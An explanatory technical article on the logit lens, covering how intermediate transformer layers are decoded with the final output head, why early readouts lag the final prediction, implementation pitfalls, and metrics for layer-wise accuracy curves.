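# Reading predictions from a model's early layers with its final output head: why they trail the final answer and what that shows

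## What it means to read a prediction from an early layer

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. It works in stages, called layers, and normally only the result of the last layer becomes a prediction. The logit lens is a technique that turns the model's intermediate state after an earlier layer into a prediction, using the same final step that the model applies at the end. These predictions are usually worse than the model's real ones and tend to improve at later layers. Researchers use them to support claims such as "the model has the answer by layer 20". Whether such a claim is justified depends on why the earlier predictions are worse, and several quite different causes can produce the same numbers.

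### From text to a probability for the next token

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be common words, fragments of rarer words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and its own way of splitting text into them. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026).

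The model starts by looking up a vector, which is just a list of numbers, for each token. In the largest version of GPT-2, the OpenAI model from 2019 on which this line of work began, the vector has 1,600 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The vectors then pass through 48 layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier token positions (never later ones) into the current position, and a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there. So the hidden state $h_\ell$, the vector that a position holds after layer $\ell$, is a sum:

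$$h_\ell = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_1) + \dots + f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector and $f_k$ is what layer $k$ adds. This running sum is usually called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever one layer adds available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it.

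After the last layer comes the output head. It first normalises the vector, which brings it to a standard scale, and then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, and these scores are the logits. The softmax function turns logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

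With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Next-token accuracy is the share of positions in real text where the model's most probable token is the one that actually comes next. The model makes a prediction at every position, so a single page supplies hundreds of test cases. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) measured an accuracy of 39.0% for GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, on 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. No model can score 100%, because most sentences can continue in more than one way.

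### The same head, applied early

Every hidden state in a model has the same number of dimensions, so the output head will accept any of them. The logit lens is this substitution and nothing more:

$$\tilde p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

At the last layer, $\ell = L$, the formula gives the model's real output. At an earlier layer it leaves something out, and Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, spell out what. The real output, written in terms of the state at layer $\ell$, is

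$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\big(h_\ell + \textstyle\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} f_k(h_{k-1})\big)\Big)$$

and the lens sets the whole sum to zero. It gives the prediction that would follow if all the remaining layers added nothing. Ordinary training never asks for this, because it scores only what comes out after the last layer. A good early readout is therefore a bit of luck that needs explaining, and a bad one is weak evidence of anything. Curth and colleagues still prefer the lens for their purposes, since they want to know how close a state is to one from which the head can read the answer directly, and have less interest in what the state would turn into after more processing.

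Two other tools will come up often for comparison. A linear probe is a separate linear model trained to predict a chosen label, such as a number or a part of speech, from hidden states. If it succeeds, the hidden states contain that information, though the language model may never use it. Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another run to see how the output changes. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, one prompt is about the location of the Eiffel Tower and the other is about the location of the Colosseum. If moving a state from the first run into the second changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", that state carried enough information to produce "Paris".

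### What the 2020 post found

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020) named the technique in a blog post, *interpreting GPT*. Nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's output head to all 48 layers, numbered 0 to 47, while the model read part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The very early layers often gave nonsense, and the next ones gave shallow guesses, which were words of the right grammatical kind or register. A decent guess at the next token usually appeared somewhere in the middle, and the later layers refined it.

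The wrong guesses are also informative. After "an aut", the middle layers proposed "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", before settling on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", they proposed "million". The true word was "billion", but the model's final prediction was a comma, so the last layer was wrong as well. A layer's prediction can match the model's final output without matching the real text, and nostalgebraist mostly measured the match with the final output. By the middle layers, the token the model finally predicted had usually risen close to the top of the ranking. The whole distribution approached the final one smoothly, as judged by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

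The one abrupt change came right after the first layer, where the readout stopped resembling the input token and looked more like the eventual output. An addendum qualified this finding after readers pointed out that KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With the order reversed, the jump was much smaller. Input tokens also often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, which is low but well above chance.

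The most relevant example here involves copying. The prompt began "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter", and its second sentence, about other times, stopped after "people say", where the next word is obviously "plasma" again. GPT-2 got it right, but under the lens the word ranked poorly until the very last layers, even though it was already in the input. nostalgebraist found this surprising and concluded that the model must keep a representation of "plasma" good enough to copy from, and retrieve it only at the end. In a passage that kept repeating itself, the pattern likewise appeared only in the upper half of the network, even after several repetitions.

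### Why it works at all, and when it need not

The transformer architecture, which all these models use, doesn't guarantee that the output head can decode a state from layer 20. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why it often can. The first is the residual connection. A layer computes $x + f(x)$, so leaving the vector alone is the easy default, and information tends to stay in the same coordinates (the same basis) unless there is some reason to move it. The second is weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights during training. Because the weights are squared, one big change is penalised more than several small ones that add up to it. If a single layer makes a change of size 1, the penalty is 1, but if four layers each make a quarter of that change, the total penalty is $4 \times 1/16 = 1/4$. Training therefore favours changing the vector gradually from input to output.

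This explanation is sensible but probably incomplete. In *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) had tried much the same method some months earlier on BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in missing words. They gave it complete sentences and tested whether the output layer could recover each input token from the intermediate layers. In most of the models it could, with accuracy above 80%. BERT-large was an exception, with far lower accuracy than BERT-base in the early layers. Both models have residual connections and the same kind of normalisation, so those two features can't be the whole explanation. A 2021 edit to nostalgebraist's post also mentions a modified decoder that helps a great deal with some models, which means the plain lens does badly on them.

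The post also warned that a model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vector arbitrarily at every layer, with each layer built to take the rotated version as input. The model would lose no information and its final output would be identical, but multiplying a state from a middle layer by $W_U$ would produce gibberish.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) worked out how to rotate a transformer's internal states without changing its output in *SliceGPT*, a paper on making models smaller. Applying a single rotation $Q$ to the entire network leaves the output unchanged, as long as the weights of every layer and of the head rotate with it. Logit-lens readouts don't change either, because the head rotates along with the states. Using a different rotation $Q_\ell$ for each block preserves the output only if one inserts an extra matrix, $Q_{\ell-1}^\top Q_\ell$,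 into the residual connection. An ordinary transformer has a plain copy there, so the extreme version of the warning isn't freely available to it.

A layer can move some information from one direction to another by reading it along the first, adding it back along the second and cancelling the original. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some components do clear out old content this way. Ashkboos and colleagues had hoped to use one shared rotation, but gave up the plan when they saw that the signals at different blocks did not line up.

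### Lag, delay and what could cause them

Two quantities describe how far early readouts trail. The lag at layer $\ell$ is the final accuracy minus the readout accuracy at that layer:

$$\mathrm{lag}(\ell) = A_L - A_\ell$$

In Balogh's measurements of GPT-2 Small, whose layers run from 0 to 11, the logit lens scores 10.8% at layer 6 and 39.0% at the end, a lag of 28.2 percentage points. The delay is the distance, in layers, between where another test finds the answer and where the logit lens first shows it. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a model completing a phrase with "worst" as the opposite of "best". The components responsible are legible through the logit lens only at layers 9 to 11, but with a learned linear correction they are legible from layer 3, a delay of about six layers. The lag can be calculated from the lens alone, but the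 delay depends on the other test, so a different test may well give a different figure.

The simplest explanation for a lag is that the model has not computed the answer yet. This must be true at the starting vector $h_0$, which depends only on the current token (and in some models its position). The best any readout can recover from it is which tokens tend to follow that one, as "Obama" follows "Barack". The model can also still be computing the answer at much higher layers. Curth and colleagues gave models short family stories and had them work out how two of the people were related by chaining together between two and ten stated relationships. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, readout accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones, as one would expect if longer chains need more layers of computation.

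An early layer may also contain the answer in a form that the output head can't read yet, but that later layers can use and eventually convert into the form the head expects. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* reports decoding accuracy of about 0.05 to 0.08 in the middle layers with the raw output head, and 0.30 to 0.36 when a learned linear map is applied first. A linear map can't do much reasoning, so a good part of that information was presumably already in the states. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) fit a map of this kind for every layer in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

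Information may also be present in an early layer without being directed at the output, in which case it may never reach the head. This is easy to confuse with a change of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues found that the unembedding interacts mostly with a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for other uses. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) describes a case in which a Qwen3 model had to count the items mentioned in a prompt. Probes recovered the count almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.99 where 1 is a perfect fit, but the output head still gave the wrong number. The probes took their input from the positions where the items appeared, while the head produces its answer from the last position, so information can be in the model but absent from the one vector that the lens decodes.

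Finally, later layers may still determine the form of the output or change the answer. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of what determines the script a model writes in, finds word fragments in Latin letters within the last ten layers, which suggests that spelling can remain unsettled very late. The answer itself changed in an example from a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran for philosophy students. One participant gave Llama-3.1-8B the pairs man and woman, king and queen, actor and actress, and then "pilot". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

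Late changes can also make the prediction worse. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the lens on character-counting questions to find where the model suppresses a correct answer. On ten-step family stories, Curth and colleagues found that Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy reached as much as 50% at intermediate layers but fell to 10% at the last one, a lag of minus 40 points by the definition above. The top token at the last layer was often a blank line of underscores. They attribute this partly to the prompt, which lacked the chat format the model was trained on.

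These causes can operate together in the same model and at the same layer. At layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, a tuned lens removes 8.2 of the 28.2 points of lag, leaving 20 that need another explanation. The "plasma" example also has more than one possible explanation. Attention may not yet have brought the word from its first occurrence to the position being decoded, or the word may have arrived early but in dimensions that barely affect the head's output. The lens can't distinguish between these explanations, because both would produce exactly the readouts that nostalgebraist saw. The word's poor rank until the last few layers is evidence against a third explanation, that "plasma" was a close runner-up all along and needed only a small boost at the end.

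## How to take a readout at every layer

One ordinary run of the model over a prompt produces every hidden state the logit lens needs. To take a readout, one chooses a token position and a point within each layer, applies the final normalisation to the vector at that point, multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix and records the distribution. This takes only a few lines of code, but most mistakes in it cause no error message. Any vector of the right length yields a valid distribution, so a bug can be mistaken for a finding about the model.

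### A toy example by hand

Suppose a model has three layers, two-dimensional hidden states and a vocabulary of three tokens. The rows of its unembedding matrix are (3, 0) for "Paris", (0, 3) for "Rome" and (2, 2) for "the". At the position where the model is about to answer, the hidden states after layers 1, 2 and 3 are (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0.6) and (2, 0.2). This example omits the normalisation to keep the arithmetic short.

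A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the hidden state. At layer 2, "Paris" gets $3 \times 1 + 0 \times 0.6 = 3$, "Rome" gets 1.8 and "the" gets 3.2. The softmax then gives "Paris" a probability of

$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+e^{1.8}+e^{3.2}} = \frac{20.1}{20.1+6.0+24.5} \approx 0.40$$

| Layer | Hidden state | Logits (Paris, Rome, the) | Paris | Rome | the | Paris against Rome only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
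| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5, 1.5, 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 2 | (1, 0.6) | 3.0, 1.8, 3.2 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| 3 | (2, 0.2) | 6.0, 0.6, 4.4 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

"Paris" gains probability at every layer but becomes the top token only at the last. The top tokens alone would be "the", "the", "Paris", which might suggest that the prediction changed suddenly, so it is worth recording probabilities and ranks too.

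### Where to read

The state at one token position predicts the token at the next position. To follow the first token of an answer, researchers therefore read the state at the last token of the prompt, as *Silent Dissent* (2026) does in a study of AI agents that give in to a majority. The state at an earlier position can't reflect anything that comes after it. Lincroft and colleagues show a readout at the word "Tower" in their Eiffel Tower prompt, where "France" ranks first and "Paris" third at layer 20. These are associations with the tower, which the model may or may not use later, and not an early answer, because the position comes before the words that ask for a location.

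With chat models, the last word of the question is usually also the wrong place to take the readout, because the chat format puts a few special tokens between the question and the answer. At the end of the question, the model is still predicting those tokens.

The next choice is where in the layer to read. The usual point is after both attention and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) have added their outputs, which gives one readout per layer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* reads before attention and again before the MLP, which shows whether attention or the MLP changed the prediction. Different reading points make layer numbers harder to compare across papers, because the state before attention in layer 8 is the same vector as the state after layer 7. Numbering conventions can add another one-layer shift, since nostalgebraist counted from 0 and many people count from 1. In Hugging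 Face's Transformers library, the list of hidden states begins with the starting vector, so entry 20 is the state after 20 layers, or "layer 19" to someone who counts from 0. Anyone reporting a result at "layer 20" should state which convention they use.

One can also decode what attention or the MLP adds on its own. *TriLens* (2026), a method for detecting hallucinations, does so at every layer. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, read six points per layer, which comes to 482 readouts for Llama-3.3-70B. Such a readout describes a contribution, and it needs care because normalisation brings every vector to the same scale. A tiny addition to the stream can look as confident as a large one. Nor is the clearest readout necessarily at the most influential place. In an 8-billion-parameter model, Pettyjohn and colleagues found the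 weakest signs of toxic language in the MLP outputs, yet modifying those outputs reduced toxicity the most. (They used lenses with a learned correction for this.)

### The final normalisation

Most current models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each dimension by a learned weight. GPT-2's LayerNorm also subtracts the mean first and adds a learned constant at the end. The lens should use the model's final normalisation, including its learned weights, because the normalisation inside the layer being read has different weights and serves a different purpose.

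Published methods differ in how they handle the normalisation. The formula in *LLM Microscope* (2025) omits it. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist plotted states after the layer norm but before applying its learned weights.

The harm this does depends on what one records. Dividing a vector by a single positive number changes the probabilities but not the order of the tokens, if the head adds no constant. In the toy example, the root mean square at layer 1 is 0.5, so normalising doubles the logits and lowers "Paris" from 0.27 to 0.21, with "the" still on top. The learned weights can also change the order. If the second dimension has a weight of 0.5, the layer 2 state becomes (1, 0.3) before rescaling, and the logits are 3 for "Paris", 0.9 for "Rome" and 2.6 for "the", which makes "Paris" the top token one layer earlier than without the weights.

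*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) explains why the head depends on this step. The final normalisation discards the vector's length, so training does not fix that length at any particular value. When the researchers removed the normalisation without replacing it, training kept pushing the logits up, which they call logit chasing. An ordinary unembedding matrix has only received vectors of a standard size. A raw hidden state may be several times too long or too short for it, which makes the probabilities too extreme or too flat.

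Normalising twice is also a mistake, and it is easy to make because, for many models, the last entry in the Transformers library's list has already passed through the final normalisation, while the earlier entries have not. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, specifies that the normalisation is applied exactly once.

This assumes a pre-LN model, in which each layer normalises its own input but not the residual stream itself. In the older post-LN design, each layer normalises the running sum, so skipping the later layers doesn't leave a simple sum for the head to decode. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) works around this for Leela, a chess-playing network, by setting the later layers' contributions to zero while keeping their normalisations.

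### Which tokens count as the answer

Most vocabularies have one token for "Paris" with a leading space and another without it, and sometimes more for other capitalisations. In running text the model will nearly always predict the form with the space, so someone who looks up the form without it will find it far down the ranking at every layer, including the last. *The Jacobian lens*, a teaching page with readouts from a small model, warns that its rankings follow only the form with the space, and only the first piece of a word that the tokeniser splits. Variants are easy to handle by adding up the probabilities (not the logits) of all acceptable forms.

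Answers of several tokens are harder to score. *Semantic Gravity Wells* scores only the first token, which is simple, but "New" could begin New York or New Delhi. *Silent Dissent* takes the first token of each content word in a name, ignoring words such as "University", and keeps the best rank among them. It also removes any token that two competing names share. This method is more careful, but a name with four content words has four chances at a good rank, compared with one for a one-word name.

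The first token of a multi-token answer also tends to appear late. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used the tuned lens to find the layer where each token of a correct factual answer first appears near the top of the ranking. In Pythia-6.9B, a 32-layer research model from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, single-token answers appeared at about layer 15, but the first token of a longer answer appeared at about layer 25. For three-token answers, the averages were roughly layer 27 for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third, each measured with the preceding tokens already in the input. A test set that includes both "Paris" and "New York City" therefore combines answers whose first tokens appear at quite different layers.

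The cleanest solution is to design the task so that each answer is a single token. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) uses single-token labels for positive and negative answers, because pooling over several tokens turns an exact readout into an approximation with a different scale. Lincroft and colleagues also found that the lens works best when the prompt has one predictable continuation. A participant in their workshop who was looking for rhymes had to rewrite the prompt because the model ranked a more common word that didn't rhyme higher.

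### The whole vocabulary or only the allowed answers

The last column of the toy table compares "Paris" only with "Rome". "Paris" leads there from layer 2, one layer before it overtakes "the". Full-vocabulary scoring shows whether the head would output "Paris" from a given layer's state, while restricted scoring shows only whether "Paris" scores higher than "Rome", which is a much weaker condition.

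On multiple-choice questions, the gap can span much of the network. Gupta and colleagues tracked the letters A to D while Pythia-6.9B answered questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. The four letters rose to the top of the ranking within the first half of the network's layers, and the model chose among them over the rest. Scoring only these four letters hides the first stage, because one of them always scores highest, even if all four rank in the thousands across the full vocabulary.

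The highest-scoring answer at a layer may also have little to do with the question. Some middle layers leaned towards A, and on a sentiment task the average readout favoured "positive" until the last layer. A layer that always ranks A first will be right on every question whose answer is A.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) includes a good control for this. The researchers fed images into a language model and checked, for each image patch, whether the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat". Even on pictures of cats with no dog in them, "dog" ranked higher until about layer 45. They therefore measured how often "dog" ranked higher on dog patches and subtracted how often it did on cat patches. By this measure, the lens was weak and unstable before about layer 50. With text, one can do the same by pairing prompts with opposite correct answers.

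For most purposes, there is no need to choose between the two scores, since one run supplies both. It is enough to store the logit and full-vocabulary rank of each allowed answer, along with the top few tokens.

### Sanity checks

At the last layer, the readout must reproduce the model's own output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* checks this for every prompt. The comparison exposes a missing or doubled normalisation, and usually a shifted list of layers. It also reveals steps specific to a model, such as the function Gemma 2 uses to keep its logits between −30 and 30, which preserves their ranking but changes the probabilities. Tiny differences from rounding are harmless. The comparison can't detect a wrong token position, because both outputs are taken from that same position. Comparing the top token of the last readout with the token the model generates when it always picks the most probable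 one catches this error.

It also helps to compare each layer's readout with a baseline that doesn't use the prompt. Gupta and colleagues found that at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, over 75% of the top tokens came from the ten most frequent tokens in the vocabulary, against 33% at the final layer. Those ten make up about a quarter of Wikipedia text, so such guesses will sometimes be right. The baseline is a single ranking of all tokens by frequency, used as the prediction at every position and scored like any other readout. If a layer's readout doesn't beat it, the score is no evidence that the layer uses the context.

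These figures come from the tuned lens, and the raw lens may tend to rank different tokens highly. A stricter baseline for a layer is its average readout over many unrelated prompts.

### Models on which the raw lens fails

The best-documented failures are in three families of open models from 2021 and 2022: EleutherAI's GPT-Neo, the multilingual BLOOM and Meta's OPT. When nostalgebraist tried GPT-Neo in 2021, the plain lens extracted little of use, so nostalgebraist added the model's last layer back in:

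$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell + f_L(h_\ell))\big)$$

This helped only in part. Belrose and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, still found nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. They also averaged each layer's readouts over many positions and found that, for most layers, this average differed from the average final output by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. Roughly, a 4-bit difference means that the layer gives a typical output token a sixteenth of the average probability that the final output gives it. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits.

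The readout fails differently on BLOOM and OPT-125M, where the top token in more than half of the layers is often the input token itself. After "the cat sat", for example, the top token would be "sat" again. On BLOOM-560M, the readout often gives the repeated token a very high probability. This error is obvious in ordinary text, but in a task where the correct next token happens to repeat the current one, it would look like a correct early prediction.

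*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) still cites BLOOM and OPT as the models on which the lens fails entirely. Evidence on newer families is more indirect. Pettyjohn and colleagues used readouts from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to detect prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in the input. On science questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark, the raw lens scored 0.68 and a trained lens 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The raw readouts evidently carry some signal there, but the scores are little evidence of whether they name the right token. *Steering off Course* (2025) gives another reason not to extrapolate between families. It tested several steering methods, including one that contrasts the readouts of different layers to get more factual answers, and results varied widely on models that earlier studies had not covered.

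### What might cause the failures

Tied embeddings are an obvious possible explanation. A model ties its embeddings when it uses the same matrix to turn tokens into starting vectors and final states into logits. If the toy model did this, the starting vector for "Paris" would be (3, 0), giving logits of 9 for "Paris", 0 for "Rome" and 6 for "the". Before any layer had run, the lens would give a 95% probability that "Paris" follows "Paris", which is the same kind of echo that BLOOM and OPT-125M produce.

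But tying can't be sufficient. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) lists both GPT-2 and OPT as having tied embeddings, yet the lens works well on GPT-2. Something in GPT-2's early layers must remove or outweigh the echo.

In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, an open research model. After a linear alignment, the tied matrix resembled the untied model's output matrix (cosine similarity 0.72) more than its input matrix (0.53). They attribute this to early training, when the learning signal from the output side is much stronger. The input layer was harder to decode in the tied model, even with a trained tuned lens. Its readout was 9.2 bits from the final output, compared with 7.0 bits in the untied model. The gap narrowed over the following layers.

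This is limited evidence about the raw lens, because the two OLMo versions used different editions of the training data and the bits measure what remains after a learned correction. Lopardo and colleagues also note that practice is shifting away from tying. Qwen3 models up to 4 billion parameters tie their embeddings, but those from 8 billion don't, nor do Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3. If tying contributes to the failures, it should affect large current models less.

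Proper normalisation rules out the overall size of the hidden states as a cause of failure, but a readout can still fail when a few dimensions are much larger than the rest. Belrose and colleagues describe "rogue dimensions", a few dimensions with very large values that appear at some layers and not at others. In Pythia-12B, two of them appear at layer 4. Suppose a state has 1,600 entries of size 1, and one of them grows to 400. The root mean square rises from 1 to about 10, so normalisation shrinks every other entry tenfold, and the readout depends largely on the unembedding matrix's weights for that one dimension.

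They point to two further problems. First, later layers may add much the same vector on every input, and the head may have come to rely on it, but the lens replaces it with zero. Second, the pattern of variation among dimensions drifts from layer to layer, often with a sharp change at the end. The documentation of their software, *Tuned Lens*, says that states may be rotated, shifted or stretched between layers, and the learned correction is meant to undo such changes. It is still uncertain which of these problems is responsible in GPT-Neo, BLOOM or OPT. Adding back GPT-Neo's last layer partly works, which suggests that this layer does some but not all of the conversion.

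### Tools

Any library that exposes hidden states is enough for a basic readout. The tools that Lincroft and colleagues list include TransformerLens and NNsight, for people who can program with PyTorch, and the National Deep Inference Fabric, which runs large models remotely for people without the hardware. Their own tool, PatchLens, runs in a browser and needs no code. TransformerLens can fold the learned weights of a normalisation into the matrix that follows it, so anyone who combines its matrices with a normalisation from elsewhere should repeat the last-layer check.

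For work on attention and MLP outputs, the *LogitLens4LLMs* toolkit (Wang, 2025) covers Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, and Pettyjohn and colleagues have released their code as OmniLens. The tuned-lens library includes ready-made corrections for several common models. *Lenses* (Goswami and Bompilwar, 2024) links to an online notebook that compares the raw and tuned lenses, a convenient way to see the difference before writing any code.

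## How to turn readouts into an accuracy curve

Reading one prompt at every layer gives the history of a single prediction. For an accuracy curve, one repeats this on a set of prompts with known answers and works out, for each layer, the share of prompts on which the readout is right:

$$A_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_\ell(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

Here $\hat y_\ell(x_i)$ is the top token of the readout at layer $\ell$ on prompt $x_i$, and $y_i$ is the correct token. The bracket is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The prompts and the scoring rule have to stay the same from layer to layer. With 100 prompts and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 5 points, so the measured accuracy at any one layer is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

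Accuracy only records whether each readout is correct or incorrect. Other measures retain more information and can give quite different impressions of the same layers.

### What the other measures add

In the toy model from the previous section, "Paris" becomes the top token only at layer 3. The table below gives several scores for the same three readouts, and the last two columns are in bits.

| Layer | Top token right? | Rank of "Paris" | Logit of "Paris" minus logit of "Rome" | KL divergence from final output | Entropy |
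|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 2 (tied) | 0.0 | 1.06 | 1.54 |
| 2 | no | 2 | 1.2 | 0.61 | 1.40 |
| 3 | yes | 1 | 5.4 | 0 | 0.69 |

By accuracy, nothing happens until layer 3. By logit difference or KL divergence, layer 2 has already made progress.

The rank of the answer shows how far it is from first place. In a real model's vocabulary, an answer can rise from 40,000th place to 3rd while accuracy stays at zero. The mean rank is sensitive to outliers, though. In a set of 100 prompts, a single rank of 50,000 adds 500 to the mean, so a median or a logarithmic scale is usually safer.

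The logit difference suits tasks with one obvious rival answer. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, uses both logits and probabilities because each leaves out some information. When a component pushes an answer down, the answer's logit falls below average, but its probability hardly changes because it was already close to zero. Probabilities can be compared between models whose logits have different scales, and they are unaffected by changes that apply equally to the whole vocabulary. The choice of measure can change a conclusion. In a patching experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the last token of the subject looked more important by probability than by logit difference.

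KL divergence compares the whole readout with the model's final distribution $p$, and it needs no correct answer:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2 \frac{p(v)}{\tilde p_\ell(v)}$$

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so it can stay large after the top token has become correct, for instance because the early readout is much less confident. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*. It compares each distribution with their average, gives the same value in either order, and has an upper limit.

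Entropy measures how widely a readout spreads its probability. Eight equally likely tokens give 3 bits, and one certain token gives 0. You can compute entropy without the correct answer or the final output, so it can't distinguish a confident right guess from a confident wrong one. When the lens on BLOOM confidently repeats the input token, the entropy is low but the readout is useless. Entropy and the top token can also change at different depths. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) found that the entropy of raw-lens readouts first rises, then falls in the middle layers before the top token settles. The rise may help the model, since *Entropy-Lens* (2025) reports that skipping the layers with the largest increases in entropy generally hurts accuracy on MMLU more than skipping those with the largest decreases, with Gemma2-2B-it as a notable exception.

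### Agreement with the truth and with the model

One can also compare each readout with the model's own final prediction:

$$G_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_\ell(x_i) = \hat y_L(x_i)\big]$$

This agreement is always 100% at the last layer, however bad the model is, because it compares each layer's prediction with the model's final one. Accuracy compares the prediction with the correct answer, so neither measure can replace the other.

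Suppose a model's final layer answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and its readout at layer 20 answers 60 correctly, a lag of 10 points. If both are right on 50 of the questions, then 20 went from wrong to right after layer 20 and 10 went from right to wrong, so 30 questions changed even though the lag is only 10 points. The two layers agree on between 50% and 70% of the questions, depending on how often they give the same wrong answer to the remaining 20. The standard error of the lag is about 5 points here, and it depends on the 30 questions that changed, not on the 50 that were right both times.

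A hard test produces the opposite pattern, high agreement with low accuracy. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) used 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets and ranked only the four answer letters at each layer of four models. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the option that Qwen3-4B eventually chose had an average rank of 1.05 at layer 25, so it must already have ranked first on at least 95 of the 100 questions. Accuracy was only 0.40 at that layer and 0.41 at the end, so the top option at layer 25 was nearly always the model's final answer but was wrong on most of the questions.

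### First appearance and commitment

For a single prompt, the natural thing to ask is when the answer arrives. One way to define this is by the first layer at which a token $y$ reaches some rank $r$:

$$a_r = \min\{\ell : \mathrm{rank}_\ell(y) \le r\}$$

The commitment layer is stricter, because the top token has to match the final prediction there and at every later layer:

$$c = \min\{\ell : \hat y_{k} = \hat y_L \ \text{for all}\ k \ge \ell\}$$

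Take an invented eight-layer model that completes "The capital of Australia is" correctly:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | the | the | Sydney | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra |
| Rank of "Canberra" | 900 | 40 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Canberra" enters the top 50 at layer 2 and the top 10 at layer 3. It first ranks first at layer 4, and it stays there from layer 6 onward. Any of these four layers could reasonably count as the point where the model had the answer.

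The commitment layer can't come before the layer where the final token first ranks top. Every answer has a commitment layer, even a wrong one, because the last layer always agrees with itself. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change at layer 30 can delay commitment by many layers. Counting how often the top answer changes between neighbouring layers helps to spot this. *What do your logits know?* (2026) does so for yes-or-no questions about images and finds more changes as the images get noisier.

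Papers use different names for the commitment layer. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, call it a saturation layer and credit the definition to Geva and colleagues (2022), while Hu calls it the settling layer. Other papers use similar names for the layer where a readout first meets some criterion. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) uses "vocabulary-commitment layer" for the layer where an emotion word first enters the top 50. Chen and colleagues define a settling depth as the first layer at which the lowest divergence so far from the final distribution falls below a threshold. They describe this as strict, but a readout that comes close to the final distribution once and then moves away still counts as settled, because the lowest value so far can never go back up.

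Recording only the layer where the correct token first ranks top can miss a delay in when it settles there. In *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, Kongmanee (2025) gave GPT-2 several documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. Moving that document to the middle left the correct token first reaching the top at a similar depth, but it took many more layers to stay there.

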